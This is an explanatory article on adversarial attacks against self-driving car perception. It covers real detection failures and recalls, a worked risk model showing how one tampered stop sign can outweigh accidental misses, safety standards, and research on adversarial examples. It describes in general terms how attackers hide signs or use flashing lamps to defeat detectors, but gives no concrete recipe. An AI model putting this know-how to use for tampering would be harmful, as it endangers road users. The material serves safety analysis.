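# Adversarial Attacks on Self-Driving Car Perception: How Rare Detection Failures Become Common

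## How a self-driving car detects objects, and how detection fails by accident

A self-driving car's software steers, accelerates and brakes with little or no human help. To do this, it needs an up-to-date list of the vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs and drivable road around the car. Engineers call the part of the system that turns sensor data into this list perception. It depends on models that learn from large collections of labelled images and recordings, and these models sometimes get a scene wrong. An adversarial attack on perception is a deliberate attempt to cause such errors by changing something in the scene or interfering with a sensor. Academic work on such attacks against driving systems dates from about 2017. In *SoK*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) counted 53 papers on attacks and defences from the first five years, and more than 86% of that work dealt with perception.

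### One stop sign, from camera to brakes

When a car approaches a stop sign, its front camera captures a frame, a grid of coloured pixels. An object detector, which is a neural network, turns the frame into a list of objects, each with a type ("stop sign"), a position (a rectangle in the image) and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score is a number that training has pushed up for things resembling the labelled signs and down for everything else, not a measured probability that the sign is there. Engineers set a threshold, say 0.5, and the software discards every entry below it. The rest of the car's software therefore receives a sign that scores 0.51 but not one that scores 0.49.

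Raising the threshold removes false detections caused by shadows and reflections, but it also removes some real objects, such as distant or half-hidden ones. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) faced this trade-off in *PaniCar* when they studied flashing emergency lights, because a threshold low enough to detect the car in every frame would also admit more false detections.

The software next combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the scene, a step called sensor fusion. Many driverless cars carry lidar, which measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses, and radar, which uses radio waves and also measures speed. Lidar can detect a flat plate on a post 40 metres ahead, and the software matches that plate to the rectangle in the camera image, but the colour and lettering come from the camera. Lidar and radar therefore provide less of a check on the camera for signs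 than for trucks, which they can detect on their own. Tesla uses neither lidar nor radar. It began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a report by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

Tracking links detections across successive frames to give each object a continuous history. The Tesla camera in Feldman and colleagues' tests recorded 36 frames a second. A car doing 50 km/h travels about 14 metres a second, so a sign that first becomes visible at 60 metres appears in some 150 frames before the car reaches it. A tracker typically reports a new object only after a few detections in a row, which filters out one-frame false detections, and it keeps tracking an object for a short while after the detector loses it. One bad frame therefore has little effect, but the tracker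 may drop a sign that the detector misses for two seconds.

Prediction estimates where moving objects will go next, for instance whether the van on the left is about to pull out. The planner then chooses the car's path and speed. If the list contains a stop sign, the planner plans a smooth stop at the line, and the control software applies the brakes. If the sign is missing from the list, the planner won't plan a stop for it unless the car also carries a map that shows the sign.

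This chain of separate stages is the traditional design. Shen and colleagues found in 2022 that it was dominant in industry because engineers can debug it and write safety rules into it. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a dataset paper from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes how research has since shifted towards end-to-end systems, which are single networks that map raw sensor data directly to driving actions. Such a network may contain no explicit list of objects, but it can still fail to respond to a sign.

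### Missed objects, false objects, and who is there to notice

The two basic perception errors are missing an object that is there and detecting one that is not. If the car misses a stop sign, it crosses the junction without stopping, and if it misses a vehicle ahead, it does not brake for it. After a false detection, the car may brake hard and risk being hit from behind, swerve, or stand still and block traffic.

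Detecting a vehicle that isn't there can cause a collision, as can missing a real one. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested both errors in a traffic simulator. They had automated cars drive through a junction without traffic lights while other vehicles crossed, and they corrupted the object information passing from perception to the control software. They ran 18,356 simulations, 9,661 of them with an injected error. Missed vehicles, phantom vehicles and late information each significantly raised the odds of a collision. Phantom vehicles probably did so because a car that stops for one halfway across a junction stays in the path of the cross traffic. The team tested only one kind of junction, and because they injected the errors themselves, their figures measure the consequences of errors, not how often perception makes them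 on its own.

The consequences of an error also depend on whether a human is watching the road. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system controls both steering and speed, but a driver has to monitor the road and be ready to take over. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system despite its name. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the system signals. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within the conditions its maker designed it for, such as certain cities, roads and weather. The robotaxis of Waymo and of Zoox, an Amazon company, work this way. Nobody has built a Level 5 car, which would need no driver under any conditions.

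The driver of a Level 2 car can see a sign that the system misses and should be able to respond, but people who supervise a machine that nearly always works become slow and inattentive, a weakness that Nascimento and colleagues also point out. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, relayed one driver's account of a Tesla with a current FSD version that did not stop at an active railway crossing and nearly drove into a train. The account does not show whether perception or planning was at fault. A driverless car has no one in the seat to brake, so another sensor, a later frame or a cautious planner has to make up for the missed detection. Remote staff usually step in only once the car is already stuck.

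Either error can happen by accident, or an attacker can cause it deliberately. An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered to make a model get it wrong. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model's internals, above all its learned parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and has to work from the target model's outputs, or from a different model that might share its weaknesses.

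### Failures that nobody arranged

The simplest accidental failures involve signs in the wrong place. In 2021 a Tesla owner, Andy Weedman, found that his Model 3 kept braking on the same empty stretch of road while Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, was on. Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign* and Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* both traced the braking to a roadside billboard with a large stop sign printed on it, which reminded drivers to stop for school buses. The detector was right in a sense, since the picture showed a stop sign, but the system failed to take into account context that a human would use, such as the sign's size and the fact that it was part of an advertisement. Pictures of vehicles can have the same effect. The Autopian's *SUV With Emergency Braking Mistakes Billboard Ad For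 Real Car* describes a Chinese SUV, the Li L9, whose automatic emergency braking was triggered by a billboard.

Driverless cars also seem open to this, although the evidence is thinner. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), an entry in a register of AI incidents, is about Jason Carr, who filmed Waymo cars stopping when he wore a shirt with a stop sign on it. Viewers objected that the car might have stopped because a man was stepping into the road. Carr then repeated the trick from the pavement, and the car stopped again, according to the car news site Carscoops. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because a car may also slow for a pedestrian standing at the kerb, and Carr's videos are not a controlled trial. Carr was trying to fool the car, but he used an ordinary printed shirt that nobody had tuned against a detector.

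Missed objects have done more damage. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's FSD in glare and airborne obscurants, such as fog and dust, to a fuller engineering analysis. It covers an estimated 2.4 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect that the cameras were impaired, or it alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since revised the software meant to detect degraded cameras. By the company's own analysis, the revision might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The investigation was still open in July, when NHTSA wrote to Tesla, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that drivers may not have known that the system was impaired or that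 they had to act. The driver, who is the backup in a Level 2 system, may therefore have failed to step in when the cameras were impaired because no warning came in time.

On 20 June 2026, heavy smoke hid an active fire scene from an empty Zoox robotaxi. No one had yet closed off the scene with cones, and the car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped, according to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). It then reversed out with guidance from a remote employee. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox found no similar events, but it recalled all 105 vehicles running the software. A week before the recall, the head of US road safety had complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

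Waymo cars repeatedly entered roadworks in the same year. In Phoenix, they failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active work lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, gives two possible causes for the May events: the software did not recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Only the first is a perception failure. Still, the five failures in Phoenix on 19 April are what one would expect when identical software repeatedly meets the same difficult scene.

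Many robotaxi errors have nothing to do with detection. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that detected a flooded lane on a fast road and slowed down but did not necessarily stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or began to stop, for school buses and then drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. In both cases the car detected the object but its planner responded poorly, so a perfect detector would not have helped.

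### Flashing lights, in more detail

In most of these failures, outsiders know what the car did but very little about what its software did. Emergency lights are an exception, because researchers have reproduced their effect on detectors. Feldman and colleagues started from 16 documented crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked police cars, fire engines or ambulances. They used the front camera of a 2023 Model 3 to film a white Honda Civic fitted with emergency lamps, for 15 seconds with the lamps off and 15 with them on. They then ran four widely used open-source detectors on the frames. With the lamps off, the detectors' confidence that there was a car stayed above 0.9. With the lamps on, it fluctuated, and for three of the four it fell below 0.4 at times. In one pair of frames, the SSD detector's confidence was 0.98 with the lamps off and 0.03 with them on.

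The cause is lens flare. Light scatters inside the lens and spreads over the image of the car, shifting its colours away from any in the detector's training data. The detector's confidence scores rose and fell in time with the lamps, and the effect was worst in the dark. The team added three common trackers in turn to bridge the gaps between flashes, but none made up for the lost detections.

None of this establishes why the Teslas crashed. The team had no access to Tesla's detectors, and investigators had already named driver distraction as a primary cause. However, NHTSA told the researchers that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had responded badly to flashing emergency lights. Feldman and colleagues described two threat models for this effect. In the first, an ambulance is parked in the road and no one intends harm. In the second, someone sets up the same kind of lamps to make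 passing cars fail.

### Why such scenes are rare, on the road and in the data

A good detector usually fails only when a scene combines several unusual things, such as a dark road, flashing lamps and a vehicle standing in the lane. Xu and colleagues measured how rare unusual scenes are by searching logs of 6,391,012 miles of driving for what engineers call the long tail, which includes roadworks, animals or furniture on the road, special vehicles and difficult encounters with pedestrians. Automatic filters picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers kept roughly 30% of those, leaving some 2,000 miles, or 0.03% of the total. The natural failure rate, meaning how often perception errs when nobody has tampered with anything, is a separate quantity, because a car gets through most difficult scenes without trouble.

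Public training data also contain few examples of unusual objects and conditions. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) describes an attempt to merge 14 driving datasets into a collection of around a million question-and-answer pairs. Police officers and geese were still extremely rare in it, and the researchers had to add Waymo's long-tail scenes to get enough unusual material. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) classes even night driving as long-tail, because it judges what is common by the popular nuScenes dataset, where 88% of scenarios take place by day.

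Training adjusts a detector to reduce its average error over all the examples, and a kind of scene that makes up one example in ten thousand has little effect on that average. Testing tends to miss the resulting weakness if the test images come from the same sort of driving as the training images, so a detector can score very well and still be very bad at detecting parked ambulances at night. Feldman and colleagues found that BDD100K, a standard collection of 100,000 driving images, lacked pictures of emergency vehicles with their lights on after dark. So they added artificial flare to about 27,500 night-time images to train a detector on such scenes, and tested it on real footage from YouTube.

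## Why an attacker changes the arithmetic of accident risk

Most of these weaknesses pose little danger to the public because the conditions that trigger them are rare. A detector that misses a parked ambulance when its lights are flashing does little harm overall if cars seldom meet an ambulance stopped in their lane at night. This holds only if nobody creates such conditions on purpose. Someone who knows what makes a detector fail can place that trigger beside a road and leave it where many cars will pass.

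### The same average over different scenes

Accident risk is an average. Take every kind of scene s that a car can meet, and let f(s) be the share of all encounters in which ordinary traffic supplies it. Let h(s) be the expected harm when the car meets that scene: the chance that perception fails, times the chance that the failure leads to a crash, times how bad the crash is. Then:

accident risk per encounter = sum over all scenes of f(s) × h(s)

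An attacker leaves the car, its detector and its brakes as they were. A stop sign with something stuck on it is just another scene, with its own value of h. The attacker changes the frequencies. Let g(s) be how often the attacker supplies each scene, with g(s) at zero for any scene the attacker has no means of creating:

attack risk per attacked encounter = sum over scenes within reach of g(s) × h(s)

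The second sum can be large even when the first is tiny. Suppose a detector always misses stop signs with one particular pattern of marks, and that pattern appears once in a billion encounters in ordinary traffic. The pattern adds one billionth to the average miss rate, far too little to show up in test drives. If an attacker paints it on a sign, g(s) for that pattern becomes 1 and every car misses the sign.

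If no scene is more than K times as common under the attacker as in ordinary traffic, then attack risk is at most K times accident risk, because each term in the second sum is at most K times the matching term in the first. This bound is reassuring only if attackers are limited to making familiar scenes somewhat more frequent. For a pattern that nobody has ever put on a sign, f(s) is practically zero, so K can be arbitrarily large.

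Attack risk also depends on which scenes an attacker can create. People can stick things on signs or shine lights at cars, but they can't rebuild a motorway. If none of the scenes within reach makes the detector fail, attack risk stays low however cleverly the attacker chooses. The second sum therefore has to be measured for each car, and the car's accident record doesn't show whether it is large or small.

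### One tampered stop sign

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a production car. Count one car's whole approach to one stop sign as an encounter, and count a miss when the car fails to register the sign in time to stop. Suppose the detector misses one ordinary sign in a million encounters. This is its natural failure rate, p₀. Suppose also that someone has altered a sign so that cars miss it in half of their approaches, which makes the attack success rate per approach, p₁, equal to 0.5. If a share a of all encounters involves a tampered sign, then for each encounter:

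misses by accident = (1 − a) × p₀

misses by attack = a × p₁

Attacks cause more misses than accidental failures do once a exceeds p₀/(p₀ + p₁), which here is about two encounters in a million. Even if cars missed the tampered sign in only 1% of approaches, the threshold would still be low, at one encounter in ten thousand. Improving the detector in ordinary traffic lowers the threshold. If p₀ were one in ten million, the threshold would be two encounters in ten million. Attacks would cause the same number of misses as before, but those would make up a larger share of the total.

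Waymo reports that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, or roughly 570,000 a day. If they met one stop sign per mile, a miss rate of one in a million would produce about four missed signs a week across all of its cities. If someone tampered with one sign at a busy junction, the same fleet might pass that sign 500 times a day.

| Illustrative figures | Whole fleet, ordinary signs | One tampered junction |
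|---|---|---|
| Encounters per day | about 570,000 | 500 |
| Chance of a miss per encounter | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Missed signs per day | about 0.6 | 250 |
| Time between crashes, if 1 miss in 1,000 causes one | nearly 5 years | 4 days |

Even at a quiet junction, a tampered sign that the fleet passed slightly more than once a day would cause as many misses as all the ordinary signs combined.

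The last row of the table also depends on how often a missed stop sign leads to a crash. Usually it doesn't, because the junction may be empty, the other driver may brake, or the lidar may detect the crossing vehicle. If c₀ is the chance that an accidental miss ends in a crash, and c₁ is the chance that a miss caused by an attack does, the threshold becomes p₀c₀/(p₀c₀ + p₁c₁). If c₀ and c₁ are equal, they cancel out and the threshold is still two in a million.

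A crash may well not be equally likely after an attacked miss and an accidental one. An attacker can pick a junction where the cross traffic is fast and hidden by a hedge, which raises c₁. But accidental misses probably cluster in fog and glare, which also impair the other sensors and other drivers, whereas a tampered sign on a clear day leaves everything else working. Suppose this made a crash a hundred times less likely after an attacked miss than after an accidental one. The threshold would rise to about 200 encounters in a million. The junction in the example accounts for nearly 900 in a million, so it would still cause more crashes than all the accidental misses.

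### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

Computer security researchers dealt with this difference between chance and malice long before it became a concern for self-driving cars. *Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, discusses cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which machines identify one another. Researchers kept finding faults in well-known protocols years after publication, even though a protocol has only two to five messages. One disastrous flaw in a 1982 protocol went unnoticed until 1994. Protocols are hard to get right because an opponent can alter messages at will. Their designer is in effect programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier's foreword to *Security Engineering* describes the easier problem of programming Murphy's computer, where a program has to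 keep working despite random errors and mistakes.

Anderson and Needham describe a fraud against a large British bank. The bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, so that cash machines could check it while the mainframes were busy overnight. Nothing linked the PIN to the account number. Random damage to a strip would hardly ever turn one customer's account number into another's and leave the PIN intact, so the design would have passed any test against random errors. But a thief with a card-encoding machine wrote a victim's account number on his own card, typed his own PIN, and took the victim's money. He then taught other thieves to do it. Someone planning a roadside attack could likewise find a combination that chance almost never produces, and other people could then repeat it easily.

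Simulations of driving software have measured the difference between random perception errors and deliberately chosen ones. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) started with a statistical model of a good camera-and-lidar detector's mistakes. They tuned a driving system until 100 random draws from this model caused no collision in any test scenario. They then searched for errors that would cause one. They made perception lose a vehicle completely, found the shortest gap in detection that still caused a crash, and restored detections bit by bit for as long as the crash still occurred.

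The search produced collisions in all five scenarios, with two different planners. Most of the error sequences it found scored above the 99th percentile on standard measures of perception quality, so the detector was performing unusually well by those measures. In one left turn across oncoming traffic, a single missed detection among 390, combined with position errors averaging six centimetres and slight heading errors, was enough to cause a collision.

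A hundred random samples without a crash are weak evidence of safety, since they rule out only failure rates above about 3% (at 95% confidence). Sadeghi and colleagues also fed the errors directly into the planner, so the experiment does not show that anyone could produce them by changing a real scene. Small random changes to the errors made most of the crashes disappear, which helps explain why random sampling never found one and suggests that an attacker would need to be precise. Sadeghi and colleagues could not calculate the total probability of these crash-causing errors, so they could not say whether ordinary driving produces them often enough to matter.

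A search for hardware and software faults gave an even more lopsided result. *Design and Assessment of Safe Autonomous Vehicles* reports that random sampling found no faults that would lead to collisions in Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Jha's team then used a probabilistic model, which predicted 561 such faults, and confirmed 460 of them by injecting them into a full simulation.

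### How engineers count accident risk

Carmakers assess accident risk under two International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards. The first, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a dead sensor or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (how badly it could hurt someone, S0 to S3), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, E0 to E4) and controllability (how easily the driver or others could still avoid harm, C0 to C3). Together the ratings determine how strict the development process must be, from ordinary quality management up through levels A, B, C and D.

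A malfunction that could kill and that hardly anyone could control requires level D in an everyday situation, rated E4. Each step down in exposure lowers the requirement by one level, so the same malfunction requires only level A in a very rare situation, rated E1. This is a sensible way to allocate effort when ordinary traffic determines how often each situation comes up, but a poor one when an attacker can make cars meet a very rare situation 500 times a day. A driverless car also has no driver to improve the controllability rating.

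When a detector misses a sign, the hardware and software have usually run as designed, but the model wasn't good enough for the scene. ISO 21448 covers such shortcomings under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers fix or restrict the hazardous scenarios they know of, and search for unknown ones with analysis, simulation and road tests until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low. A pattern that hides a stop sign from a detector is an unknown hazardous scenario until somebody discovers it, and an attacker may do so before the engineers.

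The standard offers little guidance on deliberate acts. It covers misuse that a maker can reasonably foresee, but ISO (2022) excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use ("feature abuse"). The previous edition, ISO (2019), applied the same term to intentional alteration of how the system operates. Neither exclusion fits a sticker on a stop sign very well, since the person who puts it there isn't using the car and never touches its software. An engineer could test a detector on dirty, faded and graffiti-covered signs and satisfy the standard without ever considering a sticker designed to defeat the detector. Considering such attacks falls more naturally to security engineers, who have a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

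### What millions of miles establish

The other way to estimate accident risk is to drive and count the failures. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how many miles this takes. If a car fails with probability F in each mile, the chance of n miles without a failure is (1 − F) to the power n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than F, a fleet has to drive without a failure until that chance drops to 5%, which takes about 3/F miles. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing that a fleet's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers would take 275 million miles without a death. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for 100 cars driving day and night.

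Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by then. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by June 2026. According to Waymo's own safety data, its cars had 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, 95% fewer than the 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. That comes to roughly three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The rate of crashes with any reported injury was 82% lower. The comparison covers only surface streets and pools every software version the company has run. Waymo considers its mileage still too short to compare deaths separately.

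An outside study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found a smaller but still large advantage over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers counted only the crashes in federal reports that a person would normally report to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. No other robotaxi company publishes its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the same figure for those companies' cars.

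These records are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, on the streets they use and in the situations they have encountered there. The records include the effects of any attacks that took place, because Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. But they contain no information about how the cars would handle a tampered sign if they have never encountered one.

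Real miles accumulate slowly, so researchers also estimate crash rates by sampling. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, built a simulated town whose human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. They made dangerous manoeuvres by other vehicles far more common, then corrected the crash count for the increase. If a sudden cut-in happens once in 100,000 miles on real roads but once in 100 miles in the test, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash. The weighted crashes per mile are an unbiased estimate of the rate in natural traffic.

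Liu and colleagues applied the method to Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, and estimated about three crashes per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The system also failed 8 of 14 tests of basic driving skills. Autoware is a research platform, and they accept that it may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. Liu and colleagues consider ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 inadequate for driverless cars, partly because both rely on scenarios fixed in advance.

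Like the tester, an attacker makes dangerous scenes more common, but the crashes happen on a real road, where no correction scales them back down. If the simulated town contained a tampered sign, the correction would rightly reduce its weight in the result to almost nothing, because the method estimates accident risk.

### Assumptions that an attacker breaks

Driverless Future, a commentary site, criticised the mileage argument for treating crashes as independent, random events with a constant rate. Waymo still uses the Poisson distribution, which describes such events, to calculate the uncertainty in its crash rates. This is a fair approximation for ordinary crashes.

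Without an attacker, the frequencies of road conditions change mostly slowly or in familiar cycles, as with rain, school terms and roadworks. An attacker can change them overnight. In the worked example, one tampered sign raises the share of tampered encounters from zero to nearly 900 in a million. Unlike fog, attackers also respond to what the operator does, for example by moving to another junction once the first one has been fixed.

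The assumption that cars fail independently is even less accurate. When a driver overlooks a stop sign because of a phone call, the next driver is no more likely to overlook it. Cars running the same model tend to fail at the same things, as Waymo's did when they drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix five times in one day. If misses in the example were independent and occurred at the natural rate, the chance of two or more at the same junction on the same day would be about one in eight million, but tampering with the sign causes 250 there in a day. The example assumes that cars miss the tampered sign half the time, rather than always, because light, speed and distance still vary between passes.

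Human drivers also share some weaknesses. If someone steals a stop sign, most drivers who don't know the junction will drive through without stopping. But people can see that a sign is missing and report it, while an altered sign that defeats a detector may still be readable to them. One advantage of a shared model is that a single software fix reaches every car.

Backup sensors raise the same problem inside one car. If the camera and the lidar each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 encounters, and their failures are independent, both will miss it once in a million. An attacker looks for a scene that defeats both sensors, or for something only one of them can recognise, such as the lettering on a sign. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers, describes a car whose camera reads a stop sign as a 45 mph limit. The car might still stop if its lidar or radar detects crossing traffic,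 or if it has a rule against crossing blind junctions at speed. Lohn adds that attackers can defeat several systems at once or find a single point of failure.

Jha is more optimistic about stop signs and considers an attack on one unlikely to cause a hazard, because tracking and sensor fusion compensate for the detector. But fusion helps less with signs than with trucks, and tracking bridges only short gaps. Jha reports that even without an attack, the 99th percentile for consecutive missed frames was 31 for pedestrians and about 59 for vehicles. Engineers can design a tracker to bridge gaps of that length, but an attacker who keeps the sign hidden from the detector for the whole approach creates a longer one.

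An attacker also makes past driving a less reliable guide to future risk. A million encounters without a miss would show, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about three in a million for similar encounters. But a fleet that has never encountered a tampered sign has no data on p₁, however far it has driven. A lack of past incidents may also mean only that few people have tried an attack or known how to carry one out.

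### If attacks are very rare

Even if this argument is correct, it could matter little in practice, because anyone who wants to cause a crash can steal a stop sign or drop a brick from a bridge without knowing any machine learning. If hardly anyone attacks perception systems, accidental failures will keep causing nearly all the harm, and engineers should spend their time improving detection in smoke and around roadworks instead.

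In the example, a sign that stays tampered for one day causes as many misses as accidents cause across the fleet in about 440 days, so accidents remain the larger problem as long as such attacks happen less than about once every fourteen months. Waymo's safety margin also supports the objection. The company estimates that its cars now have one fewer crash involving serious injury or death every eight days than human drivers would over the same distance. To cancel that benefit, attackers would have to cause an extra crash of that severity every eight days while the operator and the police looked for them. The possibility of attacks is therefore a poor argument that these cars are more dangerous than human drivers today.

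The objection is probably right about present totals, though that depends on how often attacks really occur. It is weaker as a reason to leave the problem alone. The natural failure rate depends on the car and its roads, so engineers can expect it to hold next month if neither changes much. The share of tampered signs depends on how many people want to tamper with them and know how, and one popular video could raise it within days. Totals also don't reflect an attacker's ability to choose the place, the time and perhaps the victim.

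The number of misses also depends on how long a tampered sign stays up, which the operator can influence without changing the detector. If the fleet's software flagged the junction after a few cars had driven through it, and someone restored the sign within an hour, the example's 250 misses would fall to about ten.

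## How attackers search for inputs that a detector gets wrong

The example of the tampered junction assumed that someone already had a pattern that hides stop signs. Attackers find such patterns by computation, because trying random shapes on signs would almost certainly fail. They start from a picture that the model gets right and change it in small steps, each chosen to make the model do worse. This works far more often than you would expect from the model's accuracy, and researchers still disagree about why.

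### The error set and the distance to it

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. The error set, E, contains all the points in this space that the model gets wrong. How often a random disturbance to an image causes an error depends on how much of the space around the image belongs to E, while the smallest change an attacker needs is the distance from the image to the nearest point in E.

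Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connected these two quantities. Take an image x₀ that the model gets right, and add an independent random amount to each of its n numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let μ be the share of these noisy copies that the model gets wrong. A linear model adds up its inputs with fixed weights and compares the total with a cut-off, so its boundary between right and wrong is flat. For such a model, the straight-line distance d from x₀ to the nearest error is:

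d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ(t) is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. About 1% of such numbers fall below −2.33, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. The minus sign makes the distance positive when μ is below one half. Only movement at right angles to the boundary matters. In that direction, the noise is a single random number with standard deviation σ, so it crosses a boundary at distance d with probability Φ(−d/σ). Setting this equal to μ and solving for d gives the formula.

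Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.1 and the model gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. The nearest error is then 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, from the original image. The noisy copies are typically σ√n away, which is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54. A well-aimed change can therefore cause an error every time, even though it is more than 20 times shorter than the random changes that cause one only 1% of the time. Spread evenly over the image, the aimed change alters each value by about one brightness level out of 255. The gap comes from the number of dimensions, because when there are many, nearly all of the noise goes in directions that make no difference to the model. With only three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be about 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

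Making errors rarer helps surprisingly little. If the model got one noisy copy in a million wrong instead of one in a hundred, the nearest error would be about 0.48 away, so an attacker would need a change only twice as large.

Neural networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the relation on image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture, using CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs). For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of copies failed, then searched for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction for a linear model. With one photograph of a panda, the classifier labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. The differences were largest for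 a model trained on adversarial examples, where errors were further away than predicted.

A theorem also shows, for any model, that if it gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, with μ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This bound applies to distances from the noisy copies, not from the clean picture they came from. It means that a model that makes occasional mistakes in noise cannot keep all of them far from most of the noisy copies.

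### Are these the same failures that happen by accident?

Ford and colleagues' results suggest that accidental and adversarial errors are the same errors, found in different ways. If so, an attack on a car would exploit an ordinary rare failure, and work on reliability would also make attacks harder. But their formula treats accidental errors as the result of random pixel noise, which has little in common with smoke or a billboard. The link was weaker for other disturbances. Classifiers trained on noise or on adversarial examples did worse than ordinary ones in simulated fog and low contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, the adversarially trained model was right 55% of the time, compared with 85% for the ordinary one.

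Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared the two kinds of error on a task where the right answer is never in doubt. A network had to decide whether computer-drawn curves crossed themselves. After training on 66 million drawings, it was right on 98.75% of new ones. The researchers measured how close each drawing was to being a borderline case by having a program bend the curve gradually until the true answer changed. Of the drawings the network got wrong, 53% were within the smallest distance they measured, compared with 6% of drawings in general. The network's ordinary mistakes were mostly on hard cases, such as a crossing so slight that a person might miss it too.

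An attack on the pixels then cut the network's accuracy to 12.86% with changes that were very hard to see, and the network now failed on easy drawings with big, obvious loops. When the attack could change only the shape of the curve, so that the program could have drawn every result, accuracy never fell below 94.8%. Nearly all of the adversarial errors were therefore on images that the program would never produce.

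If stop signs are like these curves, a detector's ordinary misses are mostly faded or half-hidden signs, while an attack can also hide a clean sign in good light. Engineers could then fix every miss they found on the road, and most attacks would still work. The two studies conflict less than they seem, since noisy pictures aren't ordinary ones either. When Kindermans and Staats trained their network on noisy drawings, its accuracy under the same pixel attack rose to 92.84%, much as Ford and colleagues would expect. But training on noise worked less well at double the resolution, and it used 66 million perfectly labelled drawings, while nobody has a comparable dataset for streets.

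Work since those two studies mostly supports the view that the two kinds of error differ. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of image space a network confidently assigns to a class. Photographs of cats vary in roughly 10 to 20 independent ways, or dimensions, depending on the measure. The images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network labelled "cat" with over 90% confidence varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, and most of them looked like static to a human. A region that large comes close to every picture, including pictures of trucks. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had smaller regions, but even the most resistant network's regions had about 250 dimensions. This is a correlation, and Salvatore and colleagues accept that the field has no agreed explanation.

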